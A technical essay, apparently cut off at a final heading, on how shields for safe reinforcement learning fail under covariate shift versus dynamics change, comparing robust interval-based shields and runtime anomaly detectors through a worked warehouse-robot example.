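# Covariate shift and dynamics change in shielded reinforcement learning

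## Shields built from learned models, and two ways the model can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the agent controls a robot or a car, some of those errors cause damage. A shield is a filter between the agent and its environment that is meant to prevent such errors. It allows only actions from which the agent can still meet a safety specification with the required probability. The agent still learns by trial and error, but only among the allowed actions.

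A shield needs a model to predict what an action will lead to, and engineers usually have to learn that model from data. A learned model can fail in two ways. As its policy improves, the agent may start to visit situations for which the model has little data, which is a case of covariate shift. Or the environment may change, so that the same action in the same situation now has different consequences, which is a dynamics change. Both failures have the same symptom, an unsafe outcome where the model predicted a safe one. Researchers disagree about whether a shield needs to tell the two apart, and it is not obvious that it can.

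### The shield rule

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a transition law P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected reward.

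A safety specification defines what must not happen. The simplest form is a list of safe states, and a run of the system is safe if it never leaves them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) uses this form. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) uses specifications written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and requires them to hold with at least a given probability.

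Shielding for reinforcement learning goes back to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. Classical shields of that type aim for absolute safety. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, such shields block every action that has any chance of later leading to a bad state, so they may block most actions. Probabilistic shields allow a limited risk instead.

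The rule that Brorholt and colleagues use is a convenient one to fix. Let V_h(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of staying in safe states for the next h steps when starting from s. The best achievable probability of staying safe after first taking action a is then

Q_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_(h−1)(s′), summing over all next states s′.

With a risk threshold θ, the shield allows a in s exactly when

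Q_h(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.

The computation runs backwards from the horizon. V_0 is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one, and each further step assumes the safest available action. If no action in a state passes the test, Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows the safest action and any others within a small margin of its safety.

Even with a perfect model, the rule is weaker than it looks because it covers only the next h steps. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' test environments, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the final policy ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, the rate fell to zero.

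The rule also doesn't account for risks already taken. Suppose the limit is 0.20 in a three-step example from Heck and colleagues. A risky first action leads straight to the bad state with probability 0.10, and the safest continuation brings the total to 0.19, so the rule allows it. At the second step, the total from that point on is again 0.19, so the rule allows another risky action. The last step has an unavoidable risk of 0.10. An agent that takes both risky actions therefore reaches the bad state with probability 0.271, which is over the limit. To bound the total risk, a shield has to track the risks already taken.

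### Where the model comes from

All of this assumes that P is known. When the safety-relevant part of P is available, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) shows how to construct a shield that provably keeps the agent within its risk limit during and after training, though the proof applies to the model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) points out that every safety guarantee of shielding depends on the safety-relevant MDP, and that it is generally unrealistic to assume one has it. An engineer may be able to list what can happen when a robot turns a corner, but the probability of each outcome has to come from logs, a simulator or the agent's own experience.

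The simplest estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times action a was used in state s in the data, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those uses that led to s′. This point estimate doesn't reflect the amount of data behind it, so no failures in 10 attempts and no failures in 10,000 both give an estimated failure rate of zero. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues measured the consequences in simulation, using variants of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pac-Man. They built shields from between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields that relied on point estimates frequently missed the safety threshold, often while the agent earned a good reward, so reward alone would not reveal the problem.

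Logged data also rarely cover state-action pairs evenly, because they reflect an earlier policy's choices. The pairs with little or no data form the model's coverage gap. The shield affects where this gap lies because it restricts what the agent tries. When Brorholt and colleagues first recomputed their shield, after 1,000 episodes, reward dropped in several environments. The set of allowed actions had changed so much that, in their words, "the agent effectively experiences a different environment", even though the simulator's physics had stayed the same.

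### A robot with two lanes

In an invented example, a warehouse robot carries goods from a depot to a dock by either a main lane or a shortcut. A slip counts as unsafe. Each trip is one step, the shield looks one trip ahead, and its risk limit θ is 0.10. The model comes from a log of 2,010 past trips.

| Lane | Trips in the log | Slips | Estimated slip rate | True slip rate | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
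| Main lane | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | Allow |

The shield classifies the main lane correctly but misclassifies the shortcut, whose true slip rate of 0.20 is twice the limit. The point estimates rank the shortcut as the safer lane. This error is due to chance, not carelessness. A lane with that slip rate produces ten clean trips in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so roughly one in nine warehouses with such a shortcut would have a log like this one.

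At first none of this matters, since the robot hardly ever goes that way.

### Separating the visits from the law

To say what can go wrong next, it helps to split the probability of seeing a particular transition into parts. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) factor a step of interaction in this way in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. Without their terms for observation and reward, which play no role in the robot's case, the probability of a transition is

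Pr(s, a, s′) = d(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

Here d(s) is how often the agent is in state s. The product d(s)π(a | s) is the visitation distribution, or how often a policy encounters each state-action pair in a given environment. The last factor is the transition law.

A covariate shift is a change in the visitation distribution, the product of the first two factors, while the transition law stays the same. The term comes from supervised learning, where it means that the proportions of the inputs change but the relation between input and output does not. For a shield's model, the input is a state together with an action, and the output is the next state. In imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) instead treats the state as the input and the expert's action as the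 output. The dataset contains states in the wrong proportions, but its actions are still the ones the expert would take. In both uses, the distribution of outputs given inputs stays fixed. In shielding, the agent's own learning usually causes the shift. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a "distributional shift", since they reserve the phrase for changes in the mechanisms that generate the data.

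A dynamics change is a change in the transition law for at least one state-action pair. For example, in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a simulated car has to merge into traffic that switches between regimes with different density, speed and aggressiveness. The car can take the same action from the same position as before and end up somewhere else, because the drivers around it now behave differently. Tomashevskiy contrasts this with "merely introducing new states".

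The first factor, d(s), depends on the transition law as well as the policy. If a floor becomes slippery, the robot will start reaching places it rarely visited before, so a change in which states it visits does not prove that only the policy has changed. The transition law can also change at a state-action pair that the current policy never uses. This is a dormant change. For example, oil on a shortcut that the robot never takes alters P but leaves the data unchanged.

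Which of the two failures has occurred depends partly on what the modeller included in the state. If the robot had an oil sensor, and its model listed "main lane, oily" and "main lane, dry" as separate states, a spill would take the robot into a rarely visited state but leave the law unchanged. The robot here has no such sensor, so a spill changes the law.

### Model bias without any change in the world

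A second formula compares whole trajectories. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) derive it in *SAMBO-RL* for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and from a model fitted to it. Write τ for a trajectory of states and actions, p for the true transition law and π for the policy of interest. Write q for the law that generated the training data, which in the robot's case is the learned model, and π_c for the policy that collected the data. The probability of a trajectory is a product of one policy term and one transition term per step, so if both processes start from the same distribution of states, the ratio of the two probabilities splits neatly (wherever the denominator is not zero):

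q^(π_c)(τ) / p^π(τ) = ∏ [ q(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s, a) ] × ∏ [ π_c(a | s) / π(a | s) ].

Luo and colleagues call the first product model bias and the second policy shift. If the model is exact and the policy has not changed, both products equal 1. In their small grid world, even slight model bias distorted the agent's value estimates enough that it learned a suboptimal policy.

The first product compares q with p, but it does not necessarily measure how much the dynamics have changed since the model was fitted, because q may already have been wrong then. Wibowo and colleagues likewise warn that model bias does not necessarily mean the dynamics changed.

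On the shortcut, for example, the model assigns a clean trip probability 1, while the true probability is 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. Over ten clean trips the ratio is 1.25¹⁰, so the model overstates the probability of that sequence by a factor of about 9.3. For a slip the ratio is zero, because the model assigns slips on the shortcut probability 0. This bias was present before the robot's policy changed, and no event in the warehouse was needed to produce it.

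### Two cases with the same symptom

In case one, the agent learns that the shortcut saves time and begins to use it on every trip. The shield allows this because the estimated risk is zero. The robot now slips on one trip in five. In the ratio, the policy term for a shortcut trip has dropped from 1 to about 0.005, because the old policy took the shortcut on only 10 of 2,010 trips. The model-bias term has not changed, so the failure comes from covariate shift combined with a gap in the data's coverage.

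The second case is a dynamics change. The robot keeps to the main lane, but someone spills oil there and the slip rate rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The policy term stays close to 1, while the model-bias term for a slip falls from 1 to 0.1 because the model now assigns slips a tenth of their true probability.

Over the next 50 trips, the robot can expect about ten slips in either case. The point estimate predicted none in case one and one in case two. Without a record of which lane the robot took, it would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the predictions and failures alone. Yet they call for opposite treatment of the data from the 2,000 trips along the main lane. In case one, the data are still an excellent guide to that lane, which remains safe, while in case two they are out of date because the floor is no longer dry.

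### Four views on the remedy

Proposals for handling such failures fall into four views. The first is that if the environment doesn't change, the shield should account for uncertainty in its learned model and needs no alarm. Galesloot and colleagues learn an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is a range, and compute a shield that is robust to the worst-case probabilities within those ranges. The second view is that a single runtime alarm is enough if it signals when observations disagree with the model, whatever the cause. Detectors built on what Danesh and Fern (2021) call "anomaly detection by prediction failure" in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* can supply this alarm. The third view is that the transition law needs a separate test, similar to the monitor in *WATCH* (2025), which adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when the relation between input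 and output changes or the inputs shift drastically. The fourth is that the shield should track the transition law as it changes. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* by using recent transitions to re-estimate the effects of hidden properties such as friction.

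## The view that a fixed world needs honest uncertainty, not an alarm

If the warehouse floor never changes, the robot's only problem is that its model of the shortcut is based on ten trips. The engineers could have seen this when they fitted the model, by counting the trips. An alarm that compares predictions with outcomes would reveal the problem only after the robot had slipped. It seems better to calculate in advance the range of error for each estimate, given the amount of data behind it, and to have the shield plan for the worst case in that range. Galesloot and colleagues, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, and Brorholt and colleagues all build shields this way, and all assume that the transition law is constant.

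### How learning leads into the gaps

A coverage gap does no harm while the agent stays out of it, but learning tends to lead the agent into it. A policy that maximises reward under a learned model will favour actions whose value the model overestimates, and such overestimates are most likely where data are scarce. Researchers call this model exploitation.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an agent trained inside a learned simulation of its environment. The agent could easily find a policy that did well in the simulation but failed in the real environment, usually because it visited states far from the training data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as a distribution shift, since the model's accuracy depends on which states the old policy visited, but it needs to be accurate in the states the new policy visits.

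The robot's model is exactly right about the main lane and wrong by 0.20 about the shortcut. The shortcut accounts for only 10 of the 2,010 trips in the log, so the average error over the log is about 0.001. Once the robot takes the shortcut every time, the average error is 0.20, which is 201 times as large, although neither the model nor the floor has changed.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bounded the damage in terms of how far the policy has moved. They proved that a policy's true return is at least the return that the model predicts, minus

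C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ).

Here ε_m is the model's error on the old policy's data, ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, r_max is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the model fits the old data perfectly (ε_m = 0), γ is 0.99, and the policy changes by 1% (ε_π = 0.01). Then C is 400 r_max. No policy can earn more than 100 r_max, so the bound guarantees nothing.

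Janner and colleagues themselves call the analysis overly pessimistic. They measured the model's error and found that it grew as policies differed more from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly for models with more training data. Their remedy was to use the model only for short predictions that start from real states. A shield can't always do that, because a short lookahead can miss the danger, as it did on Brorholt and colleagues' two roads.

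Regular retraining doesn't remove the problem either. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) found little overlap, in simulated locomotion tasks, between the state-action pairs that the current policy visited and those that earlier policies had visited. A model with a low error on the whole history of data could still have a high error on the current policy's data, and training it to convergence barely helped. Wang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to data from policies similar to the current one. A table of counts avoids part of this difficulty because it stores each state-action pair separately instead of fitting them all with a neural network of limited capacity, but it still has no data on pairs that no policy has visited.

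Even a very accurate world model can be exploitable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. It proves that, in finite MDPs, this happens whenever the models' rankings differ at all, unless every policy is equally good under one of them. The result holds for any set of policies that allows small continuous changes, even when only near-optimal policies are considered.

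What a better model does buy is a longer horizon. Let e be the model's largest error on any state-action pair, measured as total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Let t be the largest reversal in value that the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1. No reversal exceeds t as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/e)] / 2.

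For t = 1, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.0001. The theorem is about discounted rewards, not a shield's safety probabilities, but errors compound over the horizon in both cases. Because e is the error on the worst pair, a single coverage gap is enough to undermine the theorem's guarantee.

For a long time, the usual remedy for an inaccurate model was more data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting new real-world data whenever the agent exploits the model, then retraining. With a shield, though, collecting that data may cause the accident the shield was supposed to prevent. Offline methods can't collect new data, so they make the agent avoid what it doesn't know. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes two such methods. MOPO subtracts from the reward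 a penalty proportional to the model's estimated error, and MOReL sends the simulated agent to a permanent low-reward state when it enters a poorly known region.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to safety. They train several neural networks on resampled versions of the data and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of missing data. Each network estimates noise in the environment as a separate quantity. One of their safety filters counts leaving the region the data covers well as a failure, just like a crash. This filter had a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of failures, but it has no rigorous guarantees. Elementary statistics can provide a guarantee for a small, finite set of states.

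### An interval for each state-action pair

Take one state-action pair (s, a) and one possible next state, such as a slip. Let p be its true probability, p̂ the point estimate, and n the pair's count N(s, a) in the data. If the law is constant, the n outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the estimate is off by η or more:

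Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen error probability δ and solving for η gives

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value lies between p̂ − η and p̂ + η, cut off at 0 and 1. This interval is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Halving its width takes four times as many observations.

With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. For the robot, whose risk limit is 0.10, this gives:

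| Lane | Trips | Estimated slip rate | Half-width η | Upper bound | Point-estimate shield | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main lane | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.050 | Allow | Allow |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | Allow | Block |

The robust shield uses the upper bound in place of the estimate, which corrects the error on the shortcut. If the robot had never slipped there, it would have needed 185 trips before the upper bound fell to the limit. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but not tight. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution. These put the shortcut's upper bound at 0.31, so the shield still blocks it, but 36 trips without a slip would be enough to bring the bound down to the limit.

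The formula for η contains no policy. The old policy determined how many trips the log has for each lane, and therefore how wide the intervals are. But each interval is for P(s′ | s, a), with the state and action given, so whether it is correct doesn't depend on how often the robot takes that action in that state. The intervals here, 0 to 0.050 and 0 to 0.43, contain the true slip rates of 0.02 and 0.20 whether the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in 200 or on all of them. Covariate shift doesn't change P, so by itself it can't make a correct interval wrong. It can make an average error such as Janner and colleagues' ε_m wrong, because that error is averaged over the old policy's visits.

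The derivation assumes that n is fixed in advance. When the agent collects its own data, n can depend on the outcomes, because the agent may abandon an action after an early slip. One fix is to require the interval to hold for every possible n at once. With at most 2,010 trips, this means dividing δ by 2,010, which raises the main lane's upper bound from 0.050 to 0.073 but doesn't change the shield's decisions.

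A full model has many transitions, and their intervals must all be correct at once. Galesloot and colleagues divide δ equally among the transitions, so that the probability of even one false interval is at most δ. Because δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root, the intervals widen slowly as transitions are added. At δ = 0.1, covering 10,000 transitions requires intervals only about twice as wide as covering one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting interval MDP contains the true MDP, and every action that passes the worst-case test therefore meets the risk limit in the true environment.

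This guarantee holds only if the engineer knows which transitions are possible and every state has at least one action that passes. The engineer need not know how likely the transitions are. If no action passes, the shield has to use a fallback rule, and the theorem no longer applies.

Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two algorithms that improve an existing policy from a fixed dataset, then tested them on four benchmarks with 1,000 runs per experiment. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze, caution about the model improved performance as well as safety. The ten worst runs with the shield had a better average than all the runs without it, at every dataset size.

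### Planning against the worst law

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the planning problem as a game. The agent picks an action, then an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set U(s, a), such as all distributions that fit the intervals. Let β(s) be a proposed upper bound on the probability of an eventual violation starting from s. The robust Bellman operator B looks one step ahead:

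(Bβ)(s) = min over a of max over μ in U(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′),

summing over next states s′, with (Bβ)(s) = 1 if s is already a violation. If (Bβ)(s) is at most β(s) in every state, then looking another step ahead never reveals more risk than β already includes. In that case β is a valid upper bound for an agent that plays as safely as possible against the worst law in the set. For specifications about sequences of events, the method adds a small automaton that records the relevant part of the past.

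The agent tracks the risks it has already taken with a violation budget, which starts at the total risk allowed. At each step it chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. No state may get less than its β, and the expected next budget under the worst law may not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the robot has a risk budget of 0.10 for a single trip. Always taking the shortcut has a worst-case risk of 0.43, which exceeds the budget. But if the robot takes the shortcut with probability w and the main lane otherwise, the worst-case risk is 0.43w + 0.050(1 − w), which stays within the budget for any w up to about 0.13. So the budget shield lets the robot take the shortcut on about 13% of its trips, whereas a shield that tests each action separately would never allow it. The robot's true risk would be about 0.043.

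If the same budget covers two trips and the robot takes the main lane first, it has about 0.053 left for the second trip, just enough for the main lane again. With three trips there is no valid shield, because the worst-case risk of using the main lane three times is 0.14. The true risk is only 0.06, but the modest uncertainty about each trip adds up.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it admits satisfies the specification under every law in the uncertainty set. They also prove that, given an exact β and mild assumptions, the shield is optimal, meaning that for every policy that is safe throughout the set, some admitted policy earns at least as much reward. If the set contains the true law, every admitted policy also satisfies the specification in the real environment. The reward lost relative to the best truly safe policy shrinks towards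 zero as the intervals tighten and the computed β approaches its exact value.

In experiments on six simulated environments, the robust shields met the required safety probability. Reward was low with few samples, but as the samples increased it approached the reward under a shield built with perfect knowledge. In a version of Pacman with slippery movement, the smallest sample sizes left so much uncertainty that no shield could satisfy the specification, as in the robot's three-trip problem.

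These results are weaker evidence of safety than the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and an agent that violates its specification in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation. The experiments also used a simulator to sample every state-action pair equally often, which a warehouse operator with only its own logs can't do. A changing policy therefore could not reach pairs that were missing from the model's data.

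### Learning the model as the agent explores

Brorholt and colleagues deal with the harder case, in which the only data come from the agent's own episodes. Their algorithm knows which transitions are possible and counts how often it observes each one, starting from zero. Every 1,000 episodes, it estimates an interval MDP from the counts and computes a new robust shield that looks 100 steps ahead with a risk limit of 0.05. Between updates, the agent learns by trial and error. It takes the allowed action it currently rates best on 95% of steps and picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on the other 5%.

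They repeated each run 100 times in five environments, with between 202 and 2,000 states. The agents had to keep an aircraft clear of another plane, get an ant past a predator, cross a field of sinkholes, choose between two roads (crossroads) or collect checkpoints near a gravity well (gravity). The unshielded agents also received penalties for accidents. The final policies in crossroads and gravity differed most:

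| Environment | Shield | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | None | 40.1% | 9.57 |
| Crossroads | Learned | 0.0% | 5.12 |
| Gravity | None | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Gravity | Learned | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Gravity | Computed from the true model | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The penalties didn't deter the unshielded agents because the rewards for risky behaviour outweighed them. The last two rows show how much reward the shielded agent lost by not knowing the true model. With the true model, it earned more than twice as much in gravity at almost the same risk, so safety didn't require giving up most of the reward lost there with the learned shield.

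The results were less impressive in the aircraft environment, where the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. Few actions passed the test, so the shield mostly used its fallback rule. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it so often that the route's intervals became narrow. Other routes looked more dangerous because their intervals were wide, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre route, even though some of the others may have been safer.

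These experiments do not directly test the Hoeffding guarantee. By default, Brorholt and colleagues used linearly updating intervals, which have no such guarantee for finite data. In this study, those intervals performed better than PAC intervals, whose estimates sometimes remained too imprecise for any action to pass.

### Known risks and missing data

The aircraft result points to a weakness in the shield rule. A robust shield blocks an action if the action's upper bound is too high, but a high upper bound can mean either that the action is dangerous or that nobody has tried it enough. Brorholt and colleagues make this point about their own shield.

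If the robot had slipped on 387 of 1,000 trips in a third lane, that lane's upper bound would be 0.43, the same as the shortcut's, and the shield would treat the two lanes identically. But the third lane's interval would run from 0.34 to 0.43, so the lane would almost certainly be over the limit, while the shortcut's interval runs from 0 to 0.43 and leaves the question open. The intervals distinguish a known risk from missing data, but the shield's rule loses this distinction because it uses only the upper bound.

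This matters because a blocked action produces no new data. If the shortcut's true slip rate were 0.01, the probability of ten clean trips would have been 90%. The shield would still block the shortcut, and the robot would never make the 175 further clean trips needed to unblock it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* already raised the concern of excessive pessimism and suggests that it may be one of the bigger obstacles to better performance.

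Learning the true slip rate means taking a risk of unknown size. In 185 trips on the shortcut, the robot would slip about 37 times if the rate is 0.20 and about twice if it is 0.01. Brorholt and colleagues accept the risk by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps, or about five times in a 100-step episode. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, agents in the predator and gravity environments missed more promising routes. But a robust shield's guarantee covers only policies that obey the shield, so it does not cover the steps on which the agent ignores it.

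The violation budget allows a more controlled compromise. If the robot takes the shortcut on 13% of its trips, it collects 175 more observations in roughly 1,350 trips without exceeding its risk limit. This works only because the main lane leaves some of the budget unused. Frauenknecht and colleagues' filter can expand in another way, because a neural network can generalise from data near the edge of the known region. Intervals that treat each pair separately can't do this, so 2,000 trips on the main lane provide no information about the shortcut.

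Even so, this view works well in case one. When the robot tries to switch to the shortcut, the shield blocks or limits its use, so nobody has to wait for repeated slips to learn that ten trips were too few. The drawback is that the shield may restrict a lane that is safe.

### The dry-floor interval after an oil spill

In case two, by contrast, the upper bound of the main lane's interval for the slip rate is 0.050, but the rate after the spill is 0.20. The shield still allows the lane because its data are plentiful. The statistics are correct, but the 95% confidence covers only the error from sampling a dry floor 2,000 times, not whether the floor would stay dry. If the shield keeps learning, new trips enter the counts, but pooling them with 2,000 old ones corrects the estimate only slowly.

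More data from before the spill would make the interval even more misleading, because the interval narrows as the model of the dry floor improves. The adversary in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' game may pick a different transition law after every step, so their guarantee holds for a slip rate that varies over time, provided it stays inside the interval. That covers rates up to 0.050 after 2,000 dry trips, but only up to 0.023 after 200,000.

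Engineers could widen the intervals to allow for spills. To cover this one, they would have to add at least 0.15 to the main lane's upper bound. The shield would then block that lane even on a dry floor, leaving the robot with no lane that passes the test. An uncertainty set can cover small changes without making the shield too restrictive, but it can't do so for a change that would make the only good option unsafe.

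The robot quickly gets evidence of the spill. On the oily floor, the expected number of slips in the next 50 trips is ten. If the slip rate were no higher than 0.050, the chance of ten or more would be less than 1 in 5,000. A robust shield uses the interval to choose actions but does not check whether new observations still fit it.

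## The view that one alarm for any mismatch is enough

The missing step is to compare each trip's outcome with the model's prediction. This reveals the slips in both of the robot's cases, but not their cause. On the second view, a robot that slips on one trip in five should stop using that lane, whether the cause is oil or a log with too few trips, and its engineers can find out which while it stands still.

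### The same first response for every cause

Finding the cause of a mismatch takes data, and collecting each data point near a hazard risks an accident. The robot slips about twice in every ten trips spent on diagnosis. It is safer to switch immediately to a fallback controller, a simple controller that engineers already trust, and to diagnose afterwards.

Some designs already use a single alarm for any mismatch. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) lists several reasons why a learned safety filter can fail, including unfamiliar sensor inputs and a wrong model of the dynamics. It adds a single halting rule that stops the robot if the filter's models disagree strongly even about the fallback action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a controller by Musau and colleagues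 that computes the states a short time ahead and passes control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. This look-ahead depends on the accuracy of its model, so it doesn't replace an alarm for errors in that model.

The argument assumes that the fallback is safe whatever the cause of the mismatch, and it may not be. A drone that lands whenever its vision system becomes unreliable may land in trees or on a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) therefore adjusts the drone's normal flight to keep a safe recovery area always within reach.

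The alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a humanoid robot's learned stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of tests on unfamiliar motions. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 metres per second, but somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second the robot became hard to stop. A dynamics change can make stopping harder still, because a robot needs more distance to brake on an oily floor than was measured on a dry one. Engineers who rely on a fallback still have to assume some limit on how far the transition law can change.

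### Judging one step at a time

PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, dates from 2023 and remains a common baseline. It consists of several neural networks that predict a distribution over next states from the current state and action. After each step, PEDM draws several predictions ŝ from each network and compares them with the actual next state s′. The score is

z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²,

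the squared distance to the nearest prediction. A transition therefore counts as normal if any one of the predictions came close. To set the threshold, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, took the highest score that PEDM gave to held-out normal data.

Researchers usually rate such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested PEDM on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. PEDM scored 0.95 or more on four of five severe changes, but only 0.59 to 0.74 on minor versions of the same changes.

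This method works poorly for the warehouse robot. If a slip counts as an error of 1 and a clean trip as 0, the normal data already contain errors of 1, because the robot sometimes slips on a dry floor. With the threshold at the highest normal score, the alarm fires at every slip if a tie triggers it and never fires if a tie doesn't. The spill only makes slips more frequent, and an alarm can detect that only by adding up errors over time.

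### Adding up errors over time

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* took this approach in 2021 with a recurrent implicit quantile network, or RIQN. Such a network keeps a memory of past observations and learns the distribution of the next one. Danesh and Fern drew eight samples from each of five networks, and used the average distance between the samples and the actual observation as the error e. They then applied CUSUM, a cumulative-sum method from 1954. In its one-sided form, the sum after step t is

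g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k),

where ν is the normal average error and k is a small allowance that pulls the sum back to zero when nothing is wrong. The alarm fires when g reaches a threshold. Danesh and Fern set the threshold to 0.01 and the allowance to 0.0018.

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN in seven simulated environments with four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of dynamics change. For dynamics changes, the average AUROC in each environment was between 0.78 and 0.87, and the average detection delay was between 2.6 and 6.7 steps. But the alarm also fired at 7% to 16% of normal time points. They considered this rate far too high for practical use and called for an improvement by orders of magnitude.

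For the robot on the main lane, let ν be the predicted slip rate of 0.02 and k be 0.08. Each slip then adds 0.90 to the sum and each clean trip subtracts 0.10. The sum tends to fall back to zero on a dry floor, but after the spill it rises by 0.10 per trip on average. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes after about 19 trips, during which the robot slips about four times. On a dry floor, a false alarm occurs about once in 3,800 trips.

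On the shortcut, where the model predicts no slips, the same alarm fires slightly sooner. So the method works in both cases, but it allows a few slips each time. The robust shield avoids these slips on the shortcut.

### One condition for unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, designed a detector for both kinds of failure. They count a transition as abnormal if it is unlikely given the agent's training experience, which includes transitions in states the agent rarely visited and in familiar states whose transition law has changed.

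Prashant and colleagues' detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress the next state and then reconstruct it, given the previous state. Reconstruction is accurate for transitions that were common in training and poor for rare ones. To set the alarm threshold, they run the agent in the training environment and record the reconstruction errors. The threshold is the error that a chosen fraction δ of these errors fall below. The alarm fires if all five networks' errors on a new transition reach the threshold. This procedure is a form of conformal prediction, which turns scores into decisions by ranking them against a calibration set.

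The tests used four simulated environments, with 2,000 episodes in each. Half of the episodes were unaltered, and the rest had random disturbances to the actions or different physical parameters such as gravity. The new detector's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 for unfamiliar states and between 0.73 and 0.81 for altered environments. PEDM's AUROC for altered environments was between 0.65 and 0.80, and was lower than the new detector's in all four.

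The guarantee in the title is much weaker than it sounds. Prashant and colleagues state that the threshold guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, but with δ = 0.05, 95% of normal errors also lie above the threshold. If the five networks' errors were independent, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of normal transitions would set off the alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false alarms. More fundamentally, calibration on normal data can't show how large the errors will be after an unknown change.

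### Broken rules

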